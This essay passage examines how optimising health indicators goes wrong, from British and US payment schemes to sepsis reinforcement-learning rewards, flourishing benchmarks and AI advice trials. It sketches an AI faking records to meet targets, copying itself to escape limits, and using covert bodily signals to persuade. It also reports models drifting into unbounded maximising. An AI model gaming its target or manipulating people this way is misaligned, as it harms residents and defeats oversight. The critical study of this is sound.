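Britain has also paid family doctors to improve patients' blood pressure, the measure the town is tempted to use. The Quality and Outcomes Framework, which began in 2004, initially linked up to a quarter of a practice's income to about 146 indicators, including the share of patients whose blood pressure was below a set level. Stephen Campbell and colleagues reported in 2009 that care for asthma and diabetes improved faster at first, then slowed. Aspects of care that earned no payment got worse for patients with asthma or heart disease, and patients saw their usual doctor less often. People value being treated by a doctor who knows them, much like the bus driver's companionship, but no indicator paid for it.

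Iain Carey and colleagues also found in 2009 that blood pressure readings just below the payment threshold had become more common than readings just above it. A doctor who gets 151 can reasonably measure again and may stop at 149, so the average recorded pressure can fall without any dishonesty. When the government stopped paying for some indicators in 2014, recorded lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell 62 percentage points below the expected level. Doctors probably still gave much of the missing advice but no longer recorded it. However, rates of some laboratory tests also fell, which changes in record-keeping alone can't explain.

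The most important result is the scheme's effect on deaths, which Andrew Ryan and colleagues estimated in 2016 by comparing Britain with similar countries. They estimated that it had reduced deaths from the targeted conditions by about 4 per 100,000 people a year, a difference that could be due to chance. Controlling blood pressure prevents strokes, so the most likely explanations for the small effect are that many doctors were already doing it and that the payments added little. England still supports the approach. In 2025 it dropped 32 of the 76 remaining indicators and moved much of the money to preventing heart disease and strokes, with higher rewards for controlling blood pressure and cholesterol.

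Medicare has fined US hospitals since 2012 if too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. Readmissions for the first conditions covered fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. Part of this gain is real, because hospitals had started to plan discharges better and telephone patients at home. But Christopher Ody and colleagues showed in 2019 that 48% of the improvement disappeared after accounting for a change in billing forms. The new forms let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. This made patients look sicker and lowered the readmission rate, which is adjusted for how sick patients are.

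Researchers still disagree about whether the fines killed people. A patient who dies at home is not readmitted, so she counts the same as one who recovered. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues reported in 2018 that deaths in the month after discharge had risen faster than before among people with heart failure and pneumonia, mainly among those whom hospitals had not readmitted. We would expect this pattern if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed. Rohan Khera and colleagues replied the same year that these deaths were already rising before the programme and did not start rising faster when Congress announced it. Hospitals had also begun treating milder cases without admission, so the patients they did admit were sicker on average.

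No analysis has settled whether the programme caused deaths, because it covered nearly all large hospitals at once and left no good comparison group. But a measure that counts a death the same as a recovery is a poor target, even if nobody has exploited it yet. Medicare has kept the fines, and under a rule it adopted in 2025 it will include patients with private Medicare plans in the calculation.

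### When cost stood in for illness

A target can also do harm without anyone changing their behaviour to meet it. American hospitals and insurers use software to choose which patients get extra help from specially trained nurses. One widely used program ranked people by the likely cost of their care. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, past spending was a common stand-in for medical need. Using spending this way seems sensible, since sick people cost more to treat and insurers already have the bills.

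Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The program predicted costs well for both Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system spent less on them for the same illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients made up 17.7% of the people the program automatically selected for extra help. The figure would have been 46.5% if equally sick people had been equally likely to be selected.

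The second figure comes from a simulation, so it shows the size of the error and not the result of a reform. Obermeyer and colleagues also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. This version changed only the quantity being predicted and kept the patients and learning method much the same.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have found the fault, because the program predicted costs accurately. Using it could also have made the data worse. A patient who gets no extra help may see doctors less, cost less the next year and receive a lower score again. The town's assistant could do the same to the resident who never has a free morning to see a doctor. Since May 2025, a US rule has required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by software that supports decisions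 about care. The rule lets hospitals decide how to look, and one that checks only whether predictions match the bills will miss this kind of fault.

### Learning to treat sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels and raise blood pressure, but disagree about the doses. Since about 2017, researchers have applied reinforcement learning to this problem. A program learns from the records of thousands of past patients which doses lead to the highest reward. Researchers can base the reward on an outcome or on markers, which allows a direct comparison of the two.

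The simplest measure to optimise is survival. In the baseline that *medR* (2026) describes, the program gets +100 if a patient leaves intensive care alive and −100 if the patient dies. Survival matters, but this reward counts a patient who dies a week after leaving as a success. The program also gets the reward only once, after dozens of decisions. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that such sparse rewards make it hard to work out which decisions helped. For example, a patient may survive despite a bad dose on the first night.

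Markers can be measured every few hours. The usual one is the SOFA score, which rates failure in each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, so a higher total is worse. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its reward on SOFA because the score suits a sequence of decisions better than a final outcome does. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) also bases its reward on SOFA, but adds a limit on lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

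The original SOFA score is a flawed target because part of it depends on the treatment. A patient with slightly low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1 point for her circulation. If a doctor corrects the pressure with a small dose of noradrenaline, she gets 3. This hardly matters when doctors use SOFA to describe a patient, because someone who needs the drug is usually sicker. But a program rewarded for lowering SOFA is penalised for giving a drug that she may need.

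Most designers now mix markers with survival. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives 15 points for survival and takes away 15 for death. At each step it adds

−0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

and takes away another 0.025 if SOFA stays the same above zero. The function tanh is close to its input for small changes but never exceeds 1, so no single change in lactate can outweigh survival. If SOFA falls by 2 and lactate by 1, the program earns 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77 points.

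That cap is a sensible precaution against one kind of over-optimisation, but at least on paper it allows another, even in a formula short enough to check by hand. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step, then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps. The program loses only 2 points for the jump because of the cap, and gains 1.52 for each fall, or about 6.1 in all. It ends about 4 points ahead, though the patient is back where she started. Without the cap, the rise and the falls would cancel. No program is known to have learned to do this, and it would be hard to do to a real patient. The designers also limit the total reward, which restricts how much a program could gain this way.

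*medDreamer* (2025) uses a reward of the same form. *DeepEN* (2025), which concerns tube feeding in intensive care, takes a different precaution by rescaling the marker rewards over each patient's whole stay so that they can't outweigh survival. In these designs, survival is the aim and the markers are hints about which decisions helped. That is more defensible than using markers alone, but it doesn't settle how much weight the markers should get.

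Researchers can't easily tell from the records which reward is best. They usually check whether patients did better when their doctors happened to act as the program would have. But doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so a program that recommends small doses can look good just because the patients who got small doses were less sick. Testing in a simulator has a similar weakness, because the simulator was trained on the same records. And a program trained on SOFA will naturally do well when researchers score it on SOFA.

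In the most persuasive recent result, from 2025, Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the narrow question of when to add a second drug, vasopressin. The program would have given it to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. In records from other hospitals, patients whose treatment matched the program's advice had about 19% lower odds of dying in hospital. A randomised trial could now test the advice and count deaths, as CAST did for heart rhythm drugs. In 2026, much of the rest of the field was still comparing rewards on old records.

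### Raising a total without helping anyone

A system judged on the health of a whole population can improve its result without making anyone healthier, most simply by changing who is counted. England's health service has removed nearly 830,000 people from family doctors' lists of registered patients since November 2025, according to Pye (2026), in *Stop list GP cleansing until impact is independently reviewed, say doctors*. The aim was to make the lists accurate, since many of these people appeared to have moved away, and there is no sign that anyone meant to improve health figures. Doctors still want an independent review of whether the removals are safe.

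Such a change can alter an average without affecting anyone's health. Suppose 8,000 of the town's 100,000 registered patients have dangerously high blood pressure. If the assistant removes 2,000 people who don't answer letters, of whom 500 have the condition, the rate falls from 8% to about 7.7%. People who don't answer letters may be ill, homeless or unable to read English, so removing them can improve the figures even when the aim is honestly to tidy the list. Surgeons can similarly lower their death rates by refusing the riskiest patients, and Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates has this effect.

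Moving people between groups can raise every group's average without changing anyone's health. Suppose three "healthy" residents have health scores of 90, 80 and 60, and two "ill" residents have scores of 40 and 20. The averages are about 77 and 30. If a new test reclassifies the person with 60 as ill, the averages rise to 85 and 40. Doctors call this stage migration, because better scans can move cancer patients into later stages and make survival appear to improve at every stage. An assistant that screened residents more thoroughly might get credit for improving health in both groups.

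Births raise a harder problem, because whoever sets the target must decide how to count people who don't exist yet. If the assistant maximises total QALYs, it has a reason to encourage as many births as possible. A town of 1,000 people at 0.1 produces 100 QALYs a year, more than the 80 produced by a town of 100 people at 0.8. If the assistant maximises average QALYs, it has a reason to discourage births to parents whose children are likely to be disabled or poor. If it minimises DALYs, an empty town scores best, since nobody there loses any health. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to compare populations of different sizes, and every simple rule has consequences that most people reject. A health department avoids the question because it doesn't choose who is born, but an assistant that advises on contraception, fertility treatment and housing for families would affect who is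 born, even if the council hadn't considered the question.

Cuba may show what can happen when a government pushes doctors to improve a health figure. Its government sets doctors targets for infant mortality, and the reported rate is famously low. Gilbert Berdine, Vincent Geloso and Benjamin Powell argued in 2018 that doctors were recording some babies who died soon after birth as stillbirths, which don't count towards the rate. Cuba reported about six late stillbirths for every early infant death, while the ratio in comparable data from other countries was between one and three. Correcting for this would raise the rate from 5.8 deaths per 1,000 births to between 7.4 and 11.2. They also cite reports that doctors pressed women with risky pregnancies to have abortions. The high ratio suggests misreporting but doesn't prove it, and nobody knows how often doctors pressed women to have abortions.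 Even the corrected rate would be good for the region, so Cuba's health care probably deserves part of its reputation.

Berdine and colleagues add that Cubans live longer partly because few of them can afford or obtain a car, which keeps road deaths down. Restricting freedom can thus produce a real improvement in health, one that accurate and complete records would show. If riding a motorbike, climbing a mountain or drinking with friends has no value in the target, any gain in expected health, however small, would justify a ban. Governments also restrict dangerous activities, often with good reason. Seat belt laws save many lives for a trivial loss of comfort, and smoking bans protect other people. But legislators weigh these measures against what people lose, and voters can remove legislators who get it wrong.

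The pandemic forced a choice much like the one over the bus driver's ten units. In 2020 many English care homes barred visitors for months to keep out a virus that was killing their residents. Early on, with no vaccine and little testing, this was easy to defend. But some homes kept tight restrictions long after vaccination, while residents with dementia stopped recognising their families and others died without seeing them. The daily figures included infections but not loneliness. Relatives campaigned for years, and since April 2024 regulations in England have required care homes to let residents have visitors except in exceptional circumstances.

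## Limited roles for health indicators in AI systems

England's rule on care home visits guarantees residents some company without requiring homes to maximise visits, and otherwise leaves staff free to work on preventing infections. The town's council could restrict its assistant in a similar way, either by protecting other things from the assistant's efforts to improve health or by setting a point at which those efforts stop.

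The retired bus driver's case shows how much this can help. She starts by putting 2 of her ten units of time and effort into health and 8 into companionship, which gives a welfare of 2.77.

| Instruction to the assistant | Health | Companionship | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise health | Nearly 10 | Nearly 0 | Falls without limit |
| Maximise health, but leave at least 3 units for company | 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
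| Bring health to 6, then stop | 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| Best possible division | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, anything left out of the target falls to its lowest possible level. A floor raises that level, and a stopping point stops the search before it gets there. Both restrictions leave her better off than she began, although neither rewards the assistant for her company. But the gains depend on the numbers the council picks. If it told the assistant to bring her health to 9, her welfare would drop to 2.20.

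### Keeping a reading within a range

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that AI systems should pursue goals the way a body regulates itself. A body needs enough water but not too much, and extra water doesn't make up for a lack of food. He calls such goals homeostatic, after the biological term for this self-regulation. A simple version gives the assistant a penalty to keep as small as possible:

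penalty = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the current level of something, tᵢ is its target and wᵢ is its importance. Because of the squaring, one large shortfall adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same total. Suppose the bus driver's sleep and company each have a target of 10 and a weight of 1. If both are at 8, the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8. If her sleep rises to 10 while her company falls to 6, the penalty is 0 + 16 = 16, even though the two levels add up to the same total as before.

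Aiming for a target suits blood pressure better than maximising does, since pressure that is too low can make a person faint. Pihlakas also expects a system with such targets to stop acting once everything is close to its target, and to have little reason to resist people who change the targets. He has not established the last point, and he lists as an unsolved problem how to make a system accept new targets without resisting the changes or causing them itself.

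A target range doesn't stop the assistant from faking the reading. If the bus driver's record shows 155 and the target is 130, editing the record removes the penalty just as effectively as treating her. When England's ambulance services and family doctors had thresholds to meet, their recorded figures clustered at values that just met them.

Some targets are also impossible to reach. If the bus driver develops an illness that no treatment can control, the penalty never goes away, and the assistant has a reason to keep spending her time on it. Pihlakas accepts that people must sometimes abandon such a goal, so somebody has to decide when to do so.

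One commenter on Pihlakas's essay raised a deeper objection, using the example of an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and slightly dislikes all effort. It could copy its own program, delete the part that makes it avoid effort, and leave the copy to guard the bin with no limit on its effort, raising the chance of success from 99.99% to 99.9999%. Pihlakas replied that homeostatic goals are necessary for safety but not sufficient, and that a system with many goals would take into account the damage the copy did to the others. This safeguard covers only damage to things its goals include. The council would be better protected if it denied the assistant the power to launch other programs.

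A system given a range won't necessarily stay within it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simulated tasks lasting 100 steps. In one task, the model had to keep a level near a target while it fluctuated randomly. Each unit the model added earned 1 point, but a level 11 units above the target brought a penalty of 110 points. The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted into maximising without limit. When they had two levels to manage, they sometimes maintained one and neglected the other.

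Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task only ten times per model, and both models are far behind current ones, so the failure rate today may be much lower. But a controller not much more complicated than a thermostat could do the task. If the council wants software to hold a reading within a range, it should probably use an ordinary controller and keep the language model for explaining the results to residents.

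### Floors under the rest of life

Ruan and colleagues use floors to protect the parts of life that a health measure leaves out. They propose Return on Flourishing (ΔF/C), which divides the change in people's flourishing, compared with what would have happened otherwise, by the resources spent. Flourishing has six parts: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. The physical part combines people's own ratings of their health, pain and sleep with records such as injuries and sickness absence. They warn that some of these records are ambiguous. Sickness absence, for example, can rise because people are sicker or because they find it easier to get help.

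A good overall return isn't enough for approval. An organisation should normally introduce or expand an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

- The overall return is positive.
- No important part of flourishing falls below a minimum agreed in advance.
- No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
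- No feasible alternative would do better.

Ruan and colleagues imagine a company that uses AI to change about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense that their work matters. An ordinary business review would count this as a success. Under the five conditions, the company would have to redesign the jobs, for example by guaranteeing retraining or giving workers a share of the gains, and then test the new version. The conditions would also stop the town from expanding an exercise scheme that improved residents' heart health but took up the evenings they used to spend with their families.

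A floor protects only what somebody thought to measure. The assistant can still push everything down to the floor, as it did with the bus driver's 3 units of company, so the floor's height matters a great deal. Ruan and colleagues want the affected people to help set it, because an organisation left to choose its own minimum could pick one it was sure to meet.

Their paper also suggests that AI systems maximise R = αΠ + βF, where Π is profit or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. With equal weights, a gain of 10 in profit would outweigh a loss of 8 in flourishing. This conflicts with the five conditions, which are meant to block such trades. Since Ruan and colleagues say the framework isn't ready to serve as a reward function, the council could reasonably adopt the conditions and ignore the formula.

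### Scoring what an assistant writes

Developers can check an assistant more quickly by scoring its answers. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 questions covering faith and the six domains of the Global Flourishing Study.

A model's health score on the benchmark is the geometric mean of three marks, which is the cube root of their product. The first mark is the share of exam questions on anatomy, medicine and nutrition that the model gets right. The second is the rating that other language models, acting as experts, give to its written answers about health. The third covers its answers on other subjects, such as money, where health is relevant. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the 2025 results, got 78, 92 and 80, which gives a health score of 83.

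The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven domain scores, which is supposed to stop strength in one domain from hiding weakness in another. It does this only when the weakness is extreme. A zero in any domain would make the overall score zero, but a merely poor score lowers it very little. The o3 model scored 43 for faith and still got 72 overall, while an ordinary average would have been 73.

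A bigger problem is that the judging models seem to have rated written answers highly for sounding practical and kind, whether or not the medicine was sound. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 23% of the medical exam questions right, about what it would get by guessing among four options, yet its written health advice scored 88. The much more capable o4-mini got 77% on the exam and 86 for its advice. Hilliard and colleagues plan to compare these ratings with human experts' ratings. They also acknowledge that the benchmark tests single replies, and that only a study following people over time could show whether the advice helps them flourish.

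*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular Reddit replies, including for effectiveness and warmth. This is decent evidence that the models write good advice, but people also have to be able to use it. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people invented medical cases to work through. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of the cases, but people using those models did so in only about a third. According to the University of Oxford, participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and the replies mixed good and poor recommendations. The researchers concluded that developers should test such systems with real users before release, much as drug companies run clinical trials.

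### Waiting to see how people fare

The UK AI Security Institute has run a trial of roughly this kind. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, randomly assigning most to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships and a control group to discuss hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% had. But the well-being of people who had discussed a problem was no better than that of the control group.

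One short conversation is a weak treatment, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI advice can help. People's reports of following advice may not mean much, since about 60% of the hobby group also said they had followed some. People also don't accept everything an AI recommends. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. Still, the trial gives the council a good reason not to judge its assistant by how often residents follow its advice.

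Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use this trial to argue, in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, that every provider of AI assistants should offer at least one optional mode trained and tested on how users fare later. Developers usually train language models on people's immediate preferences between replies, which rewards flattery and reassurance. In the proposed mode, willing users would report days or weeks after a conversation whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards their goals. They might also fill in a standard questionnaire on life satisfaction.

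Users would also choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, and the user can overrule it. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. Answering "They're probably just busy" once is harmless, but after several weeks of the same answer, the user may have put off facing the truth.

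Judging an assistant this way is slow and gives noisy results. A trial needs about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation. The town could compare two versions of its assistant with that many people, but it could not work out which of several hundred messages had helped the bus driver. Anderson and colleagues therefore also suggest signals that are easier to collect, such as a model's prediction of the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. That prediction is itself a surrogate endpoint, and even robust statistical methods for surrogates can fail once a system is optimised to improve the surrogate.

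The assistant could also influence the later answers. It might reduce the bus driver's regret by persuading her that she had never much wanted to visit her sister. Ruan and colleagues cite a three-week experiment in which people with a more flattering chatbot became less satisfied with face-to-face company and more likely to return to the chatbot. Researchers who followed up by asking only how participants liked the chatbot would probably have missed the harm.

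Bodily data could play a modest part in this mode. Anderson and colleagues want assistants to look for problems that build up over many conversations, including disrupted sleep and growing dependence. If the bus driver's watch recorded three weeks of broken sleep, the assistant would have a reason to ask how she is. It wouldn't need to maximise a sleep score, and if she answered that her grandson had been staying, it could drop the subject.

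### Guidance that people agree to

An optional coach is one example of a wider programme set out in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from several universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare today's alignment research to psychology when it mostly studied mental illness. Preventing harm is essential, they argue, but a system can avoid every forbidden action and still do people little good. They want developers to aim for flourishing at every stage, from choosing the training text to testing the finished system. They treat health as one of several goods and warn against maximising well-being as a single quantity.

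Laukkonen and colleagues also argue that positive aims could guide a system in situations that no list of prohibitions covers. This is plausible but largely untested. They accept that people agree more easily about harms than about the good life, so they would let users and communities decide what a system should promote. They distinguish guidance that a user has authorised, such as help in sticking to her own long-term goals, from goals that someone else defines or enforces on her behalf. They compare authorised guidance to seeing a doctor, who knows more than the patient but leaves the final choice to her.

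By that standard, the council can't agree to coaching on a resident's behalf. Each resident would have to choose it and be able to stop it.

Bodily data can undermine that choice if people don't know how a system uses it. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment with 24 people who wore virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two, the chatbot received the readings and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning it. In the other two, it received neither. Participants had one conversation of each type before they learned about the sensing and one of each afterwards.

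Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole experiment, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without. Once they knew, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance, but there was no clear sign that the readings had less effect on their opinions.

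The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot could tell what people were feeling. It received the readings and the instructions together, so either could have caused the difference. It was also more assertive with the readings, using question marks in 68% of its replies rather than 92%, and that alone might have made it more persuasive. Participants always learned about the sensing at the halfway point, so fatigue or practice could explain some of the later change. The sample was small and came from a university, and participants rated their opinions right after each conversation. The result is a reason for caution, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much influence bodily data adds.

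Telling people that a system is sensing their bodily signals may not be enough to protect them. One participant knew the chatbot was using the signals but couldn't tell how. Wei and colleagues recommend an indicator that stays on while a system is using bodily data, a way to turn off the sensing without losing the service, and a log of the data the system received. The town should adopt all three. An assistant that could detect when residents were flustered might persuade more of them to take their tablets, but the same method would work just as well for selling them insurance.

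### When someone refuses help

The hardest cases arise when a sensor suggests danger and the person wants no help. Doctors have well-developed rules for handling refusals. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions. Anyone who wants to override a patient must show that an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it or communicate a choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, and an unwise choice doesn't prove that someone has failed it.

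In 1993 a man with schizophrenia in a secure hospital refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. The surgeon put the man's chance of surviving without the operation at 15%. A judge found that the man understood the risk and upheld his refusal, and the man survived. If a patient lacks the capacity to decide, others must decide in the patient's best interests and consider the patient's past wishes. In an emergency, doctors can treat an unconscious patient unless they know the patient has validly refused the treatment in advance.

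A bodily reading can sometimes help us judge whether a person is able to make a decision. A woman with diabetes whose blood sugar has fallen very low may become confused and angrily push away the sugary drink that would help her. The low reading is evidence that she is in danger and that her refusal may not reflect what she wants. Most readings don't help with this judgment. A blood pressure of 155 over 95 doesn't make a bus driver less able to think, and neither does a low heart rate variability.

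Some devices already act on bodily warnings without asking permission each time. Certain insulin pumps pause insulin delivery when a sensor predicts that blood sugar will fall too low. An Apple Watch can call emergency services if its wearer falls hard and then doesn't move for about a minute. It first sounds an alarm so that the wearer can cancel the call. Both devices deal with a narrow, urgent danger, and people can agree to them in advance. Their actions are either easy to reverse or bring a human to help.

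Being able to cancel an alarm matters because false alarms usually outnumber real ones. Suppose 10,000 residents wear a sensor and two of them have an emergency each day. If the sensor catches 90% of emergencies but wrongly raises an alarm for 1% of wearers a day, it would produce about 100 false alarms for every two real emergencies. Asking those residents whether they are all right would be a small nuisance, but sending an ambulance to all of them could delay help for someone who needs it.

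The medical model gives less guidance about illnesses that change what people value. Jacinta Tan and colleagues reported in 2006 that young women with anorexia often did well on a standard test of capacity, although some valued being thin over staying alive. English law can allow doctors to treat such a patient against her will under separate mental health legislation, with safeguards such as a right to appeal to a tribunal. In a case like Miller's teenager with anorexia, the assistant should refuse to plan a fast and try to get her to a doctor, but it should not decide by itself to force treatment on her.

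Consent also works better for surgery than for assistants. A surgeon asks for consent to one procedure, whereas an assistant influences people through hundreds of small choices, such as which message to send first. Nobody could approve each of these, and blanket consent would mean very little. Consent is also not freely given if residents lose a useful service by refusing. Unlike the assistant, a doctor also answers to a professional regulator and the courts.

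These limits suggest that residents should decide in advance which warnings the assistant may act on and whom it may call. If a resident's capacity to decide is in doubt, a clinician who can talk to her should assess it, and she should be able to challenge the result. The assistant should never make that judgement itself, particularly if it has a health target, because it could then raise its score by judging that residents who refuse treatment are unfit to decide.

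The bus driver, who stopped her tablets so that she could safely carry her grandson, can explain the risk of a stroke and why she accepts it. The assistant could tell her that a different tablet might not make her dizzy and offer to book a doctor's appointment. If she says no, it should not bring the subject up again unless she does or her condition changes, and it should not use her pulse to choose a moment when she may be easier to persuade.
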